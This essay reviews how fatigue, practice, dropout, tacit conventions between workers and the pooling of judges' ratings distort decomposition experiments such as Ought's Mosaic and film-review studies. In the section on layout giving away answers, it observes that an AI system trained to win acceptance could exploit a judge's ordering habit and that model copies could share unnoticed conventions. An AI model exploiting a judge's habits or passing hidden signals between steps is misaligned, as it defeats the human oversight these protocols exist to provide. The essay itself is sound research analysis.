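A worker with a good strategy may still do worse by the end of a long session, rush when time is short, or drop out. All three affect an experiment's scores, as practice does, and can hide learning, be mistaken for learning, or make a sound protocol seem faulty.

### Tiredness within a session and over months

Fatigue within a session builds up over minutes or hours, and rest largely removes it. A decline over weeks, from boredom or a growing habit of cutting corners, would remain after a night's rest.

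Fatigue within a session is especially misleading in a tree of nodes. Because each node uses the answers from the nodes below it, a group that works through a whole tree in one sitting finishes the nodes nearest the root last, when everyone is most tired. If the group gets those nodes wrong, a researcher may conclude that people cannot combine partial answers, though the same people might have managed it an hour earlier.

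Average speed can conceal this kind of fatigue because people may get faster with practice even as they tire. In *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues (2010) had people do mental arithmetic for about 50 minutes, twice within a week. Average speed improved, mostly in the first session, which the researchers attributed to practice. But response times also became more variable in both sessions, which they attributed to fatigue.

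Tired people can also maintain their speed but make more mistakes. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* reports that office workers typed at a fairly steady speed through the morning but used the backspace key more and more. In the afternoon they slowed down as well. A judge who spends three minutes on every node may still be reading less carefully by the end.

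The best evidence about longer periods comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future*. Hata and colleagues followed crowd workers on three kinds of image task for three to nine months, and looked for a decline in accuracy among those who had completed at least 100 tasks. The workers became about 25% faster at checking answers.

| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
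|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so months of repetitive work need not make people careless. But these figures cover the minority who stayed, and anyone who grew tired of the work could leave before reaching 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole period on the task. The last tenth of that period might include the beginnings and ends of many sittings, so a decline within each sitting would be almost invisible. Crowd workers can also stop whenever they like, unlike participants in a scheduled one-hour session.

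Some workers began to cut corners without becoming less accurate. About 7% of those describing images came to use nearly the same generic but true phrases for almost every picture. A decomposer could do the same by asking "What is the best evidence for this?" at every node. The question is rarely wrong, so an error check would not catch it, but it may contribute little to the particular problem.

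Studies of more demanding judgments are harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for unclear cases. Agreement fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. As the work went on, two of the students also became more likely to give the same label many times in a row, which might mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

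Scheduling may explain much of this apparent fatigue. Agreement was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labels in later batches were much more spread out, apparently because the students had tests and deadlines. The students may also have been sitting together and talking early on, since all three reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times. If so, the early agreement was too high, and part of the later decline came from the students starting to work independently.

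Checking research claims is closer to what judges do in a decomposition experiment. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. They had to check 40 claims from each report, and a single claim can take hours, so tiredness may have caused some of their mistakes. An overall score cannot separate the effect of tiredness from the difficulty of the claims. Plotting accuracy on the hidden tests against their position in each sitting would begin to separate the two, provided that the tests appeared in random order.

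Their accuracy later rose to 90.9% over four rounds. In the later rounds, the specialists were reviewing claims again and could see evidence from an AI system, so the increase can't be attributed to practice alone.

### What breaks do

A short diversion might help if monotony is the problem. Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, put games and comics between long stretches of crowd work. Workers stayed longer and responded faster with no change in quality, according to summaries in *TruEyes* (2022) and *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022).

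*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), an earlier trial by the same four researchers, suggests that the benefit of breaks depends on the task. They recruited 270 workers on Mechanical Turk and gave each worker one of three tasks, with comics, a gambling game or no breaks, so that each combination had 30 workers. The regression results imply that workers rating Wikipedia articles, which requires careful reading, did about 4.6 times as many tasks with comics as without breaks, and three times as many with the game. When workers made rapid yes-or-no judgments about images, the game roughly halved the number of tasks they did. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of these cases.

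The trial gives little reason to expect a comic to improve workers' judgments, though a decomposition team might still want one to keep people from leaving. In that case, the team should give everyone the comic breaks from the start. If it adds them halfway through, the later results will include bored workers who would otherwise have left, and the average may change even if nobody's work does.

### Small pieces and short deadlines

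People doing decomposed work get small pieces, and in early experiments they also had very little time for each piece. The two conditions may affect people differently. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down: A Comparison of Macro- and Microtasks*, studied the effect of small pieces without a deadline. They assigned each of 110 people to one of three jobs: adding up a receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers, or transcribing about 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the job both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions, in random order. In the receipt job, the whole version showed all ten prices at once, while the split version showed one price at a time for the person to add to a running total.

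People made significantly fewer errors when a job was split into pieces, and 77% preferred to work that way. They also rated the mental workload as 6% to 9% lower. The split versions of the receipt and sorting jobs took longer, partly because people had to enter more numbers. Cheng and colleagues report that splitting added about 42 seconds to a receipt job done without interruptions, though their regression estimates only 19. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people already paused the recording.

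The interruptions were small arithmetic problems that appeared eight times during a job, roughly ten seconds apart. They slowed people adding up a whole receipt but had little effect on work split into pieces, where people were never far from a natural stopping point. The evidence for this difference across all three jobs was weak (p < .10), and interruptions had no significant effect on errors.

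Splitting work into small pieces, then, does not have to make it stressful or careless. But each participant did every piece of their own job, and the researchers had already chosen a sensible way to split it, so nobody had to make sense of a stranger's subquestion or wonder what the answer was for.

Ought's Mosaic participants had to do both, and in the first six of the seven sessions they worked under time limits, generally 90 seconds per node. Ought found that the limit forced people to split the problem, but thought the "frantic action" it caused might make the work harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for instance to 400 characters of input and 400 of output. Reading 400 characters takes about 20 seconds at an ordinary speed, and the worker can then think for as long as the answer requires while still seeing only a small part of the problem.

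Ought reported an impression and did not measure how many more nodes people got right without the deadline. But its explanation is plausible, because a deadline makes reading and typing speed matter as much as judgment. A deadline can also make ordinary practice look like a sudden improvement in reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker needs 100 seconds to answer a certain type of node correctly. With a 90-second limit, she submits unfinished answers and fails. After a few sessions she needs only 85 seconds and almost always succeeds. Without the limit, she would have been equally accurate throughout and only become faster.

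Tired people may stay accurate by slowing down, but a deadline prevents this. With only 90 seconds, they have to guess or leave the answer incomplete. To measure the harm, a team could keep the same text limit and randomly allow 90 seconds for some nodes and five minutes for others. If the extra time greatly improves the answers, the poor results under the short limit came from haste and do not show that the pieces were too small.

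### When the weaker workers leave

A group's average accuracy can change when workers drop out, even if each worker performs exactly as before. In a hypothetical experiment, five workers get 60% of nodes right and five get 80%, so the average is 70%. If the five weaker workers have left after a month, the average rises to 80%. If the five stronger workers have left instead, it falls to 60%, and the researchers might blame fatigue.

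Dropout can also distort a comparison between protocols. Suppose two similar groups of ten people work under different but equally good protocols. One protocol is so tedious that the five weaker workers in its group leave, while all ten stay in the other group. The tedious protocol finishes with a score of 80%, against 70% for the other, because its weaker workers left.

*A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* describes a two-week experiment in which only 55 of 126 workers stayed to the end, a retention rate it calls typical for crowd platforms. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) cites studies in which retention ranged from 80% after a week to 56% over a year. Teams can improve retention without raising pay. In an experiment with 680 participants, de Groot and Gadiraju (2024) found that letting workers customise an avatar that evolved as they worked could increase retention in monotonous tasks.

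Weaker workers leave selectively when they can see they are falling short. In a separate experiment for *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 1,134 people checked image descriptions. Some had to keep a rating of at least 96% on hidden test questions, while others needed only 70%. Among the 267 who had the higher standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%. Almost everyone with the lower standard carried on even after falling below it. The standard mainly affected who stayed, as it had no significant effect on accuracy.

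Some of the people who left were probably unlucky. The rating covered the last 30 test questions, so two mistakes were enough to fall below 96%. A worker with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would make at least two mistakes in 30 questions about 45% of the time. A team that displays such ratings will therefore lose some good workers along with the poor ones.

Even comparing each person's later work with their own earlier work can mislead. If people tend to leave after a bad run, those who remain will on average have had good luck early on. Their scores may then fall towards their usual level, which could look like fatigue or hide real learning.

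A team should also report how dropouts had been doing before they left. *Reliable retrieval is intrinsically rewarding* describes a study of word learning that shrank from 70 participants to 30 over five sessions. Those who left and those who stayed had similar scores in the first session. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers compared each of 19 dropouts with the 94 people who finished, using only the days on which that dropout had taken part. This is a better comparison when everyone's behaviour is changing, because it avoids comparing a dropout's first week with a finisher's whole month.

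*Conducting interactive experiments online* reports that people were no more likely to leave under one version of an economic game than under the other. Dropout rates are worth comparing, but equal rates don't show that the remaining workers are comparable. Two protocols could each lose a fifth of their workers, with one losing its best people and the other its worst.

### Separating fatigue from practice

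To separate fatigue from practice, a team needs to know both how many nodes a worker has done in total and how many they have done so far in the current session. The two counts are the same throughout a worker's first session, so no analysis of that session can show whether a change came from experience or tiredness. The counts differ once the worker rests and comes back.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new worker has a 60% chance of getting a node right. Each node she completes adds a quarter of a percentage point through practice and takes away half a point through fatigue, and a night's rest removes all the fatigue. If she does 20 nodes a day, she starts the first day at 60% and ends it at about 55%. The next day she starts at 65% and ends at about 60%. A researcher who ran a single session would report that workers get worse with experience, while one who tested them only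 at the start of each day would see steady improvement and no fatigue.

The team could measure the effects of fatigue and practice separately by varying the length of sessions. It could randomly assign some workers to sessions of 20 nodes and others to sessions of 40. Everyone has had the same amount of practice when they reach node 21, but the workers with short sessions start it fresh, while those with long sessions have already done 20 nodes that day. If the first group gets node 21 right 65% of the time and the second group 55%, the ten-point difference comes from working without a rest. Comparing node 1 with node 21 among the workers with short sessions then gives the effect of practice, because they are fresh both times.

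The team has to assign session lengths at random because people who choose their own hours stop when they are tired. Those still working late in a long session would then mostly be people who do not tire easily, and fatigue would seem smaller than it is. It is also better not to announce the length in advance, since someone who expects 40 nodes may save their energy. The team could ask everyone to set aside enough time for 40, pay them all for that time, and stop some after 20.

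Ought's contractor network was large enough to run such a test. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 55% requires roughly 375 judgments in each group. The difference in this example is the same for every node from 21 to 40, so each person supplies 20 judgments. About 19 people per group would therefore be enough if their answers were independent, and somewhat more would be needed in practice. But no published decomposition experiment appears to have recorded both numbers and varied session length at random, so nobody knows how much fatigue has masked or been mistaken for the effects of practice in this work.

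## Shared conventions that pass information between nodes

Practice changes how each worker does their own nodes. When the same people work together for weeks, their messages also start to mean more to teammates than to anyone else. A hypothetical team that has checked fifty arguments about film reviews might write "late praise, thin" to mean that the critic's compliments come near the end and are half-hearted, but a newcomer would find the note puzzling.

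Such a convention saves time and lets people pass on more under a character limit. But factored cognition assumes that a worker can complete a node using only the information in it. A judge who understands "late praise, thin" because of a month of shared history is using information from outside the node, and someone without that history might fail at the same node.

### How people come to need fewer words

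Psychologists study this effect with a game. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between the partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract tangram figure. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds with the same figures in a new order each time, and the six rounds together took about 25 minutes.

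Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and eventually called it "the ice skater". The pairs made errors on only 2% of the figures, so the short descriptions were enough to identify them.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the change as a series of small agreements. The director proposes a description, and the matcher either accepts it, often just by saying "okay", or asks for more. Matchers asked for more on 36% of the figures in the first round and 3% in the last. Once the matcher accepts a description, the director can reuse it and leave out whatever is no longer needed.

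Decomposition workers usually type instead of talking, but the same thing happens in writing. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed 83 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers who played the game by text chat. Messages again became shorter. They shrank more after the matcher had picked the right figure than after a mistake, and this effect depended on the pair's record with that particular figure, so laziness alone doesn't explain the shortening. Each pair tended to keep its own name for a figure, and these names differed between pairs. The words that pairs kept were mostly those that had distinguished a figure from the others at the start.

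The effect also appears when people play the game with words instead of strange pictures. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that these players succeed more often and write less as they go on.

Feedback appears to be essential for developing conventions. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) recounts an experiment in which people repeatedly described the same things for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer. In another experiment, the descriptions did get shorter, even though the listener could not speak and the speaker received only sparse signals of success. A worker who never learns whether a message was understood therefore has little chance to develop conventions with its reader, but telling workers whether the next worker got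 the node right may be enough.

Researchers cannot rely on message length to reveal a convention. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people who find a shorter way to say something may use the space to say more. A decomposer who always writes up to a 400-character limit could use far more shorthand in the tenth week than in the first, with no change in message length.

### What happens when the partner changes

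A director who describes the same figures six times gets practice, but can also build conventions with the matcher. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) separated these two effects by giving each director a new matcher after six rounds. Directors went from 40.7 words per figure to 8.2 with the first matcher, then back up to 30.4 with the second when that matcher knew nothing about the earlier rounds.

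The director's own practice therefore saved about 10 words per figure, and the other 22 words of the saving were lost when the partner changed. The size of the practice effect is uncertain, because this group had only eight directors and the corresponding saving in time just missed statistical significance. The effect had gone by the second round, when directors used 18.1 words with the new partner, compared with 19.1 with the old one. The researchers found no sign in the transcripts that directors announced the old label and suggested that both partners use it from then on, although this could have saved effort.

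In three other groups, the second matcher had some knowledge of the earlier conversation:

| What the second matcher did during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with first partner | Words per figure, first round with second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Listened in the same room but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
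| Did something unrelated | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Hearing the descriptions without seeing the figures did not help. Training a new decomposition worker on old messages, without the problems they referred to, might not help either. Sitting beside an experienced worker would probably help much more, but the newcomer would also learn that worker's private habits.

Conventions can also spread through a group without anyone agreeing to them. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 Mechanical Turk workers into 23 groups of four, and each person played with the other three in turn. Messages got shorter as people played with each partner, then about 50% longer when they switched to a new one. But the first description people gave each new partner was shorter than the first they had given the previous partner, and people who were not currently playing together increasingly used the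 same words.

Rotating workers within one pool is thus a poor way to prevent conventions. It slows their formation at first, but eventually the whole pool shares one. Nobody has measured how long this would take in a network of 60 contractors like Ought's, where any two people would meet much less often than in a group of four.

### Norms in the Mosaic sessions

Ought wanted a lasting group of participants partly so that they could improve their strategies together from one session to the next. To try to get this started, it held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions in late 2018, about one a week, with people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an AI safety organisation) and similar organisations. The participants put in about 50 hours in total.

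In the second session, participants worked on five SAT reading questions, each with its own tree. The software kept two people from working on the same workspace, spread effort evenly over the five questions, and made sure subquestions were resolved before the questions above them. Ought had originally wanted a person to do this scheduling, but that proved too difficult.

Each workspace showed a participant only one node, but the group also had a chat where people discussed strategy and problems during the session. Ought summarised their feedback afterwards. A second document, which grew over several sessions, collected norms that participants had proposed and ideas for splitting questions. Participants spent much of the paid hour on such discussion instead of on nodes, and this was productive, since they suggested almost all of the improvements Ought made to Mosaic in this period.

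In earlier internal trials, Ought asked people to limit what they did, for instance by not using all the available time or not opening too many pointers. It dropped these requests before sessions with outside participants became routine, and let everyone do whatever the software allowed to solve the overall question. This made taking part simpler, but participants had to settle among themselves what a considerate worker should do.

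Participants disagreed about whether a worker with time left in the budget should spend it on more subquestions or return it. If everyone returns time only when further work would be pointless, the worker above can infer from a refund that the answer is as good as it will get, but can infer nothing if some people return time because they are confused or bored. Ought came to think it matters a lot that all participants follow the same norms, but the group did not yet consistently endorse or follow the ones in its document.

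The participants solved only a few of the problems. Ought attributed this mainly to a shortage of time. The lack of settled norms may have made it worse, but no session compared a group that had agreed on norms with one that hadn't. A success would also have been hard to interpret, because participants could have passed information between nodes through the chat. Ought called these sessions exploratory and did not offer them as evidence for or against factored cognition, so allowing chat was sensible at that stage.

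Relay players also used conventions, including square brackets and strikethrough, to mark what others could skip. The meaning of strikethrough is almost obvious, but a stranger might not know what a bracket means. In Mosaic, by contrast, the software automatically exported any text in square brackets, so their function did not depend on players' shared expectations. Ought also found it helpful when Relay players kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to do and which still needed to be made more concrete.

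### When the layout gives away the answer

Some conventions let a worker succeed without doing the task. In an invented example, Tom reads a whole film review and writes two accounts of the critic's opinion, one right and one wrong, each supported by quotations. Priya sees only what Tom has written and has to choose the right account. Tom is not supposed to say which account he believes, and he never does, but he naturally puts it first. Because he has read the review, the account he believes is always the right one, so Priya can succeed by always choosing the first.

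Priya finds out after each node whether she chose correctly. After twenty nodes she senses that the first account is usually the better one, and after forty she relies on this. She now scores 100% without weighing any evidence. Neither of them has cheated or noticed the habit, and the researchers wrongly conclude from her score that the protocol is excellent.

If the software starts to shuffle the two accounts and Priya keeps choosing the first, her score falls to 50%. This figure is misleading too, because she might be right 70% of the time if she read the quotations carefully. Once she knows that the order means nothing, she will start reading again and her score should rise towards 70%, which is the figure the researchers wanted. It is therefore better to shuffle from the first node and tell everyone than to start shuffling halfway through without warning.

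A limit on text doesn't stop nodes from passing information through shared conventions. The order of two accounts can carry one bit without using any characters, and one bit is all Priya needs to choose between them. Five quotations can be arranged in 120 orders, enough to carry almost seven bits. The length of an answer, the time it took to arrive and the amount of unused budget could also carry information.

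Priya's perfect score also depends entirely on Tom's goodwill. If someone who wants the wrong account to win takes his place and puts that account first, she will be wrong every time. An AI system trained to get its answers accepted would have the same incentive to exploit her habit. Perfect results among colleagues would not reveal that the protocol fails completely against an opponent who notices how the judge chooses.

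### Written and tacit conventions

A team can write down some of its conventions, such as "give every volume in cubic micrometres" or "put a bracket around anything the next player can skip". New workers can then learn them by reading, researchers can include them in a model's instructions, and other laboratories can copy them. These written conventions are part of the protocol, so a good result that depends on them is still a result about the protocol.

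A tacit convention exists only in the habits of the people who share it, so a second team that follows the published rules exactly may get a much lower score without knowing why. A model trained on the first team's recorded nodes could learn the convention, but its developers would not know that the model was relying on it. Copies of a single model might even share such conventions without ever having worked together.

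Writing a convention down lets outsiders read it and object, but it does not make the convention harmless. If Tom's manual required him to put his preferred account first, everyone would know about the rule, but Priya still wouldn't be weighing evidence. A convention is harmful when it gives the reader the conclusion that the node was supposed to test, as Tom's ordering does. Units only help the reader understand the node's content.

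A team can't list conventions that none of its members have noticed. It is better to have an outsider try some real nodes with only the manual and note every message they can't understand. The team can then add the missing rule to the manual or tell its members to stop using the shorthand.

### Testing for conventions nobody has written down

Shuffling is the easiest test for shared conventions. Hawkins and colleagues rearranged the figures on the screen for every trial so that a speaker couldn't identify one by its position, as in "the one on the left". A decomposition team can likewise shuffle answers, quotations and subquestions whenever their order has no meaning, and can give all messages the same formatting.

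Replacing workers midway repeats the experiment with a second matcher, but the replacements must be as practiced as the people they replace. Suppose an established team gets 80% of its nodes right. If beginners take over half the places, the score on their nodes falls to 60%, but if equally experienced people from another team take over, it falls only to 72%. Conventions particular to the first team would explain 8 points of the 20-point drop, and practice the other 12. The scores should be compared on the first few nodes after the change, since the directors who used 30.4 words with a new partner needed only 18.1 a round later.

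The replacements should come from a team that has never had contact with the first. Researchers can also have each team's judges work on the other team's messages. Pairs who play the tangram game separately arrive at different names, so two separate teams should have trouble with each other's shorthand. If they have none, their messages are probably clear to any trained reader, unless both teams rely on a habit that most people bring with them. For example, Tom's replacement might well list his favourite first too, so swapping workers wouldn't change Priya's score, but shuffling would still expose the habit.

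Paraphrasing the messages shows whether the team relies on shorthand or odd turns of phrase. Someone outside the team rewrites each message, keeping its literal meaning, and the judge reads the rewritten version. A lower score might only mean that the paraphrases were bad, so outsiders should also judge both versions. For example, again with invented numbers, the team's judges might fall from 80% to 68% while outsiders fall from 66% to 65%. The paraphrases would then have lost little that an outsider could use, so most of the team's 12-point drop must come from what its members read into the original wording.

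Another method is to compare repeated material with material that is not repeated. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) does this with tangrams. People got faster at choosing figures in general, which could be practice, but they improved significantly more on the repeated ones. The comparison is harder to interpret for decomposition, because a team that repeatedly works on film reviews learns about films as well as about its teammates' wording. Conventions can also carry over to new things, as the paper's title indicates, so equal improvement on unfamiliar subjects would not rule out shared conventions.

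Banning chat closes the most obvious route between nodes, and a team can measure the effect of chat by switching it off in randomly chosen sessions. Workers could still talk about finished problems between sessions. But a ban would not have stopped Tom and Priya, because they never communicated outside the node and Priya needed only to learn whether she had been right.

Withholding that feedback as well would make it much harder for conventions to form, but it would also keep judges from learning to weigh evidence better. Judges could instead get feedback only on practice nodes written by people outside the team and shown in shuffled order. They could then learn which kinds of evidence tend to mislead them without learning the habits of the people whose messages they will later read.

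### The case for stable teams

*Huddler* (2016), however, describes familiarity among members as a fundamental condition for an effective team. It presents a system that helps crowd workers form teams with people they already know, even when time is short and availability is unpredictable.

The system is meant for complex goals, which require workers to collaborate, whereas people working separately can do simple tasks by following a workflow. On a complex job, members of a stable team can learn who is good at what and build on each other's ideas. In factored cognition, the protocol exists to make such exchanges unnecessary, so familiarity may help less. If it did help, it would also be unclear whether people had become better at writing clear nodes or better at guessing what a particular colleague meant.

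Good conventions are still most likely to start in stable teams. Most Relay players had too few turns to develop many, and the Mosaic participants had not settled on norms after seven sessions. A team could work together for a few months, with chat allowed, and write down every habit that seemed to help. A second team of equally practised people, who had never met the first, would then try the written rules on new problems, with no chat and with the order of everything shuffled. If the second team did nearly as well, the protocol would now contain what the first team had learned from experience. If it did much worse, the first team would have good reason to look for what its members had been telling each other but not writing down.

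## Disagreement between workers and the pooling of their answers

Judges who follow the same written rules still give different answers to the same node. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) therefore proposes giving a node to several workers and pooling their answers by a fixed rule. Ought pooled answers in its 2020 study of arguments about film reviews. The judges disagreed far more than Ought had expected, and the results depended heavily on how it combined their answers.

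### The film review study

The reviews were by Roger Ebert, an American film critic. For each review, an expert who had read the whole text wrote a claim they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to argue for the claim even if it was false.

Ought showed judges three versions. The first contained only the claim. The second, a tree with one level, added short quotations for and against the claim. The third, a tree with two levels, had subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Each judge worked on one step, rated from 0 to 100% how likely the claim or subclaim in that step was to be true, and gave a written reason.

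Ought analysed the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judges. The claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. There were 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the two-level trees (about 7.5 per step). Judges who saw only the claim gave a median rating of 50% to true and false claims alike, so they evidently did not know the answers beforehand.

The procedure accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed. Ought found that, with the most favourable settings, the procedure accepted 11 claims using two-level trees, and ten of them were true. Precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was therefore 0.91, but recall (the share of true claims that were accepted) was only 0.42. Accuracy over all 49 claims was 0.69, compared with the 0.51 that would have come from rejecting every claim.

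Ought picked those settings after seeing the data, to maximize recall while keeping precision above 0.80. This can be misleading. In the claim-only version, where judges were guessing, the same search found a setting with perfect precision because it accepted just two claims and both happened to be true. One-level trees reached a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought did not conclude that the second level had helped. Some judges of two-level trees also had more to read, up to 600 characters compared with 400.

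### Turning several ratings into one

Ought's rule for combining ratings had two settings, a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The lowest rating is the 0th percentile and the highest is the 100th, with the other two evenly spaced between them at 33.3 and 66.7. If the percentile is set to 25, the combined rating is 17.5%, three quarters of the way from the first rating to the second. The step passes if this figure is above the threshold.

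Ought reported three other combinations of settings for the two-level trees. The table shows the results of each combination and how it would affect two invented steps.

| Percentile and threshold | Ratings of 30, 60, 80 and 90% | Ratings of 20, 80, 85 and 90% | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 30.9%, passes | 21.8%, fails | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 52.5%, passes | 65%, passes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
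| 50th, 75% | 70%, fails | 82.5%, passes | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile is almost the lowest rating, so one doubtful judge can make a step fail. Even the most favourable settings used the 1st percentile, which made them very demanding. An average two-level tree had about 32 judgments, and one low rating among them could be enough to reject the claim. If each judge had a 3% chance (an invented figure) of rating a sound step too low, a true claim would pass all 32 judgments only 38% of the time. The number of judges per step also varied. At that 3% rate, the same sound step would have an 11% chance of failing with four judges and a 22% chance with eight.

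Ought still had a reason to be strict, because judges tended to believe what they read, and the average rating was above 50% for most steps, even those supporting false claims. Using the average would have let more false claims through, which was the error Ought most wanted to avoid. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that the best voting threshold never loosens as wrong acceptances become more harmful.

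They also show a better way to choose the settings. They collected votes from 28 language models on four kinds of checking task, chose their thresholds on half of the items and measured the results on the other half. Ought could have done the same, but each half would have had only about 12 true claims, so it would have needed many more arguments, or settings fixed in advance. Ought did set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but found that the new experiment differed too much for the threshold to be useful.

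### How errors build up along an argument

If every step must pass, a longer argument is more likely to be rejected even when all its steps are sound. If a judge passes a sound step nine times in ten, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With three independent judges per step and a majority vote, each step passes 97.2% of the time and the whole argument 89%.

| Judges per step | Four sound steps all pass | Twenty sound steps all pass |
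|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 12% |
| Majority of three | 89% | 57% |
| Majority of five | 97% | 84% |

A fixed panel uses as many judges on an obvious step as on a difficult one. In *first-to-ahead-by-k* voting, the team instead asks new judges until one answer leads by k votes. If k is three and each judge is independently right 90% of the time, the four-step argument would pass more than 99% of the time, and each step would need fewer than four judges on average. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this rule to an AI system. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in theory a million steps are manageable even if nearly one in ten of the system's individual answers is wrong.

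The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first jury theorem in 1785. It shows that a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that this result assumes the voters judge independently and are each right more often than not. The theorem would be very encouraging for factored cognition if human judges met these conditions. Better judges will outvote a judge who usually passes a certain bad step, but if most judges would pass it, a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely.

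### When judges make the same mistake

Judges who never speak to each other may still not give independent answers, because they read the same words and had the same training. Suppose the training warns judges to distrust praise for an actor, and one sound step in ten relies on such praise. Each judge passes those steps 36% of the time and other sound steps 96% of the time. Each judge still passes nine in ten sound steps on average, but a majority of three now passes a sound four-step argument 73% of the time, compared with 89% if their answers were independent. Adding judges lowers this rate slightly, since most of them reject the steps that rely on praise. With an unlimited number of judges, the argument passes 66% of the time, the same as with one judge.

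The calculation follows a model in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), which gives voters one error rate in ordinary cases and another when something misleads them all. Under the same model, shared leniency weakens a rule that every judge must pass a step. Suppose judges pass a bad step 30% of the time. If they err independently, four judges will all pass it less than 1% of the time. But suppose a fifth of bad steps have flaws so hard to spot that each judge passes them 90% of the time, and each judge passes the rest 15% of the time. The average is still 30%, but all four judges now pass a bad step 13% of the time.

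Training can make a panel less accurate even when it makes each judge more accurate. In an extreme hypothetical case, training raises judges' accuracy on sound steps from 90% to 95%, but afterwards they all make exactly the same mistakes. Three trained judges are then no better than one, and they pass a sound four-step argument 81% of the time. Three untrained judges who err independently and decide each step by majority vote would pass it 89% of the time.

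Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains under majority voting as a panel grows without limit:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one judge, which must be above one half, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The formula assumes that a hidden score determines each verdict, and ρ is the correlation between different judges' scores. If judges are 80% accurate and the correlation is 0.6, adding more judges can reduce the error from 20% to only about 14%. Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.6 between openly available language models from different families. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the typical correlation was 1, and a majority of three votes was barely better than a single vote.

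Nobody appears to have estimated this correlation for human judges in a decomposition experiment. Ought published all its judgments, so an estimate may be possible. The study's errors suggest that the correlation was not zero. At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought listed nine false claims that the procedure accepted, although its accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. At those settings, at least one judge in each panel could have objected without causing the step to be rejected, but most evidently failed to notice that the evidence was missing.

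The same problem limits voting among AI systems. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, showing it only the current position at each move. With 11 pieces on each side, voting on every move raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 on each side, the success rate with voting was only 16%. The errors were concentrated on a few hard moves that the model got wrong more than half the time, so further votes usually confirmed the mistake.

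Different models made mistakes on different moves, which is some reason to recruit judges with varied backgrounds, or to train them separately, instead of adding more people from the same course. When the model's votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it look several moves ahead, which raised success with 12 pieces to 56%. Showing human judges more of the argument might help them similarly, but it would reduce the isolation that the experiment is meant to test.

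### Faults that came from the people involved

Some weaknesses in Ought's study came from how its claims and arguments were written. The expert writers were Ought employees who understood the study's aims. The same person wrote both the claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that a two-level tree would support best. The results are therefore weak evidence about claims in general. Ought also warned that untrained experts may argue less well for false claims than for true ones. Judges could then reject false claims because they were poorly argued, but might accept the same claims from a more skilful deceiver.

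The answer key was also uncertain, because a claim's truth depended on an expert's opinion. Ought examined the 12 true claims that the procedure had rejected and found that five were ambiguous. Three of the nine false claims that the procedure had accepted were not necessarily false. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements with the expert. Having several people check each claim before anyone built an argument would have caught many of these cases.

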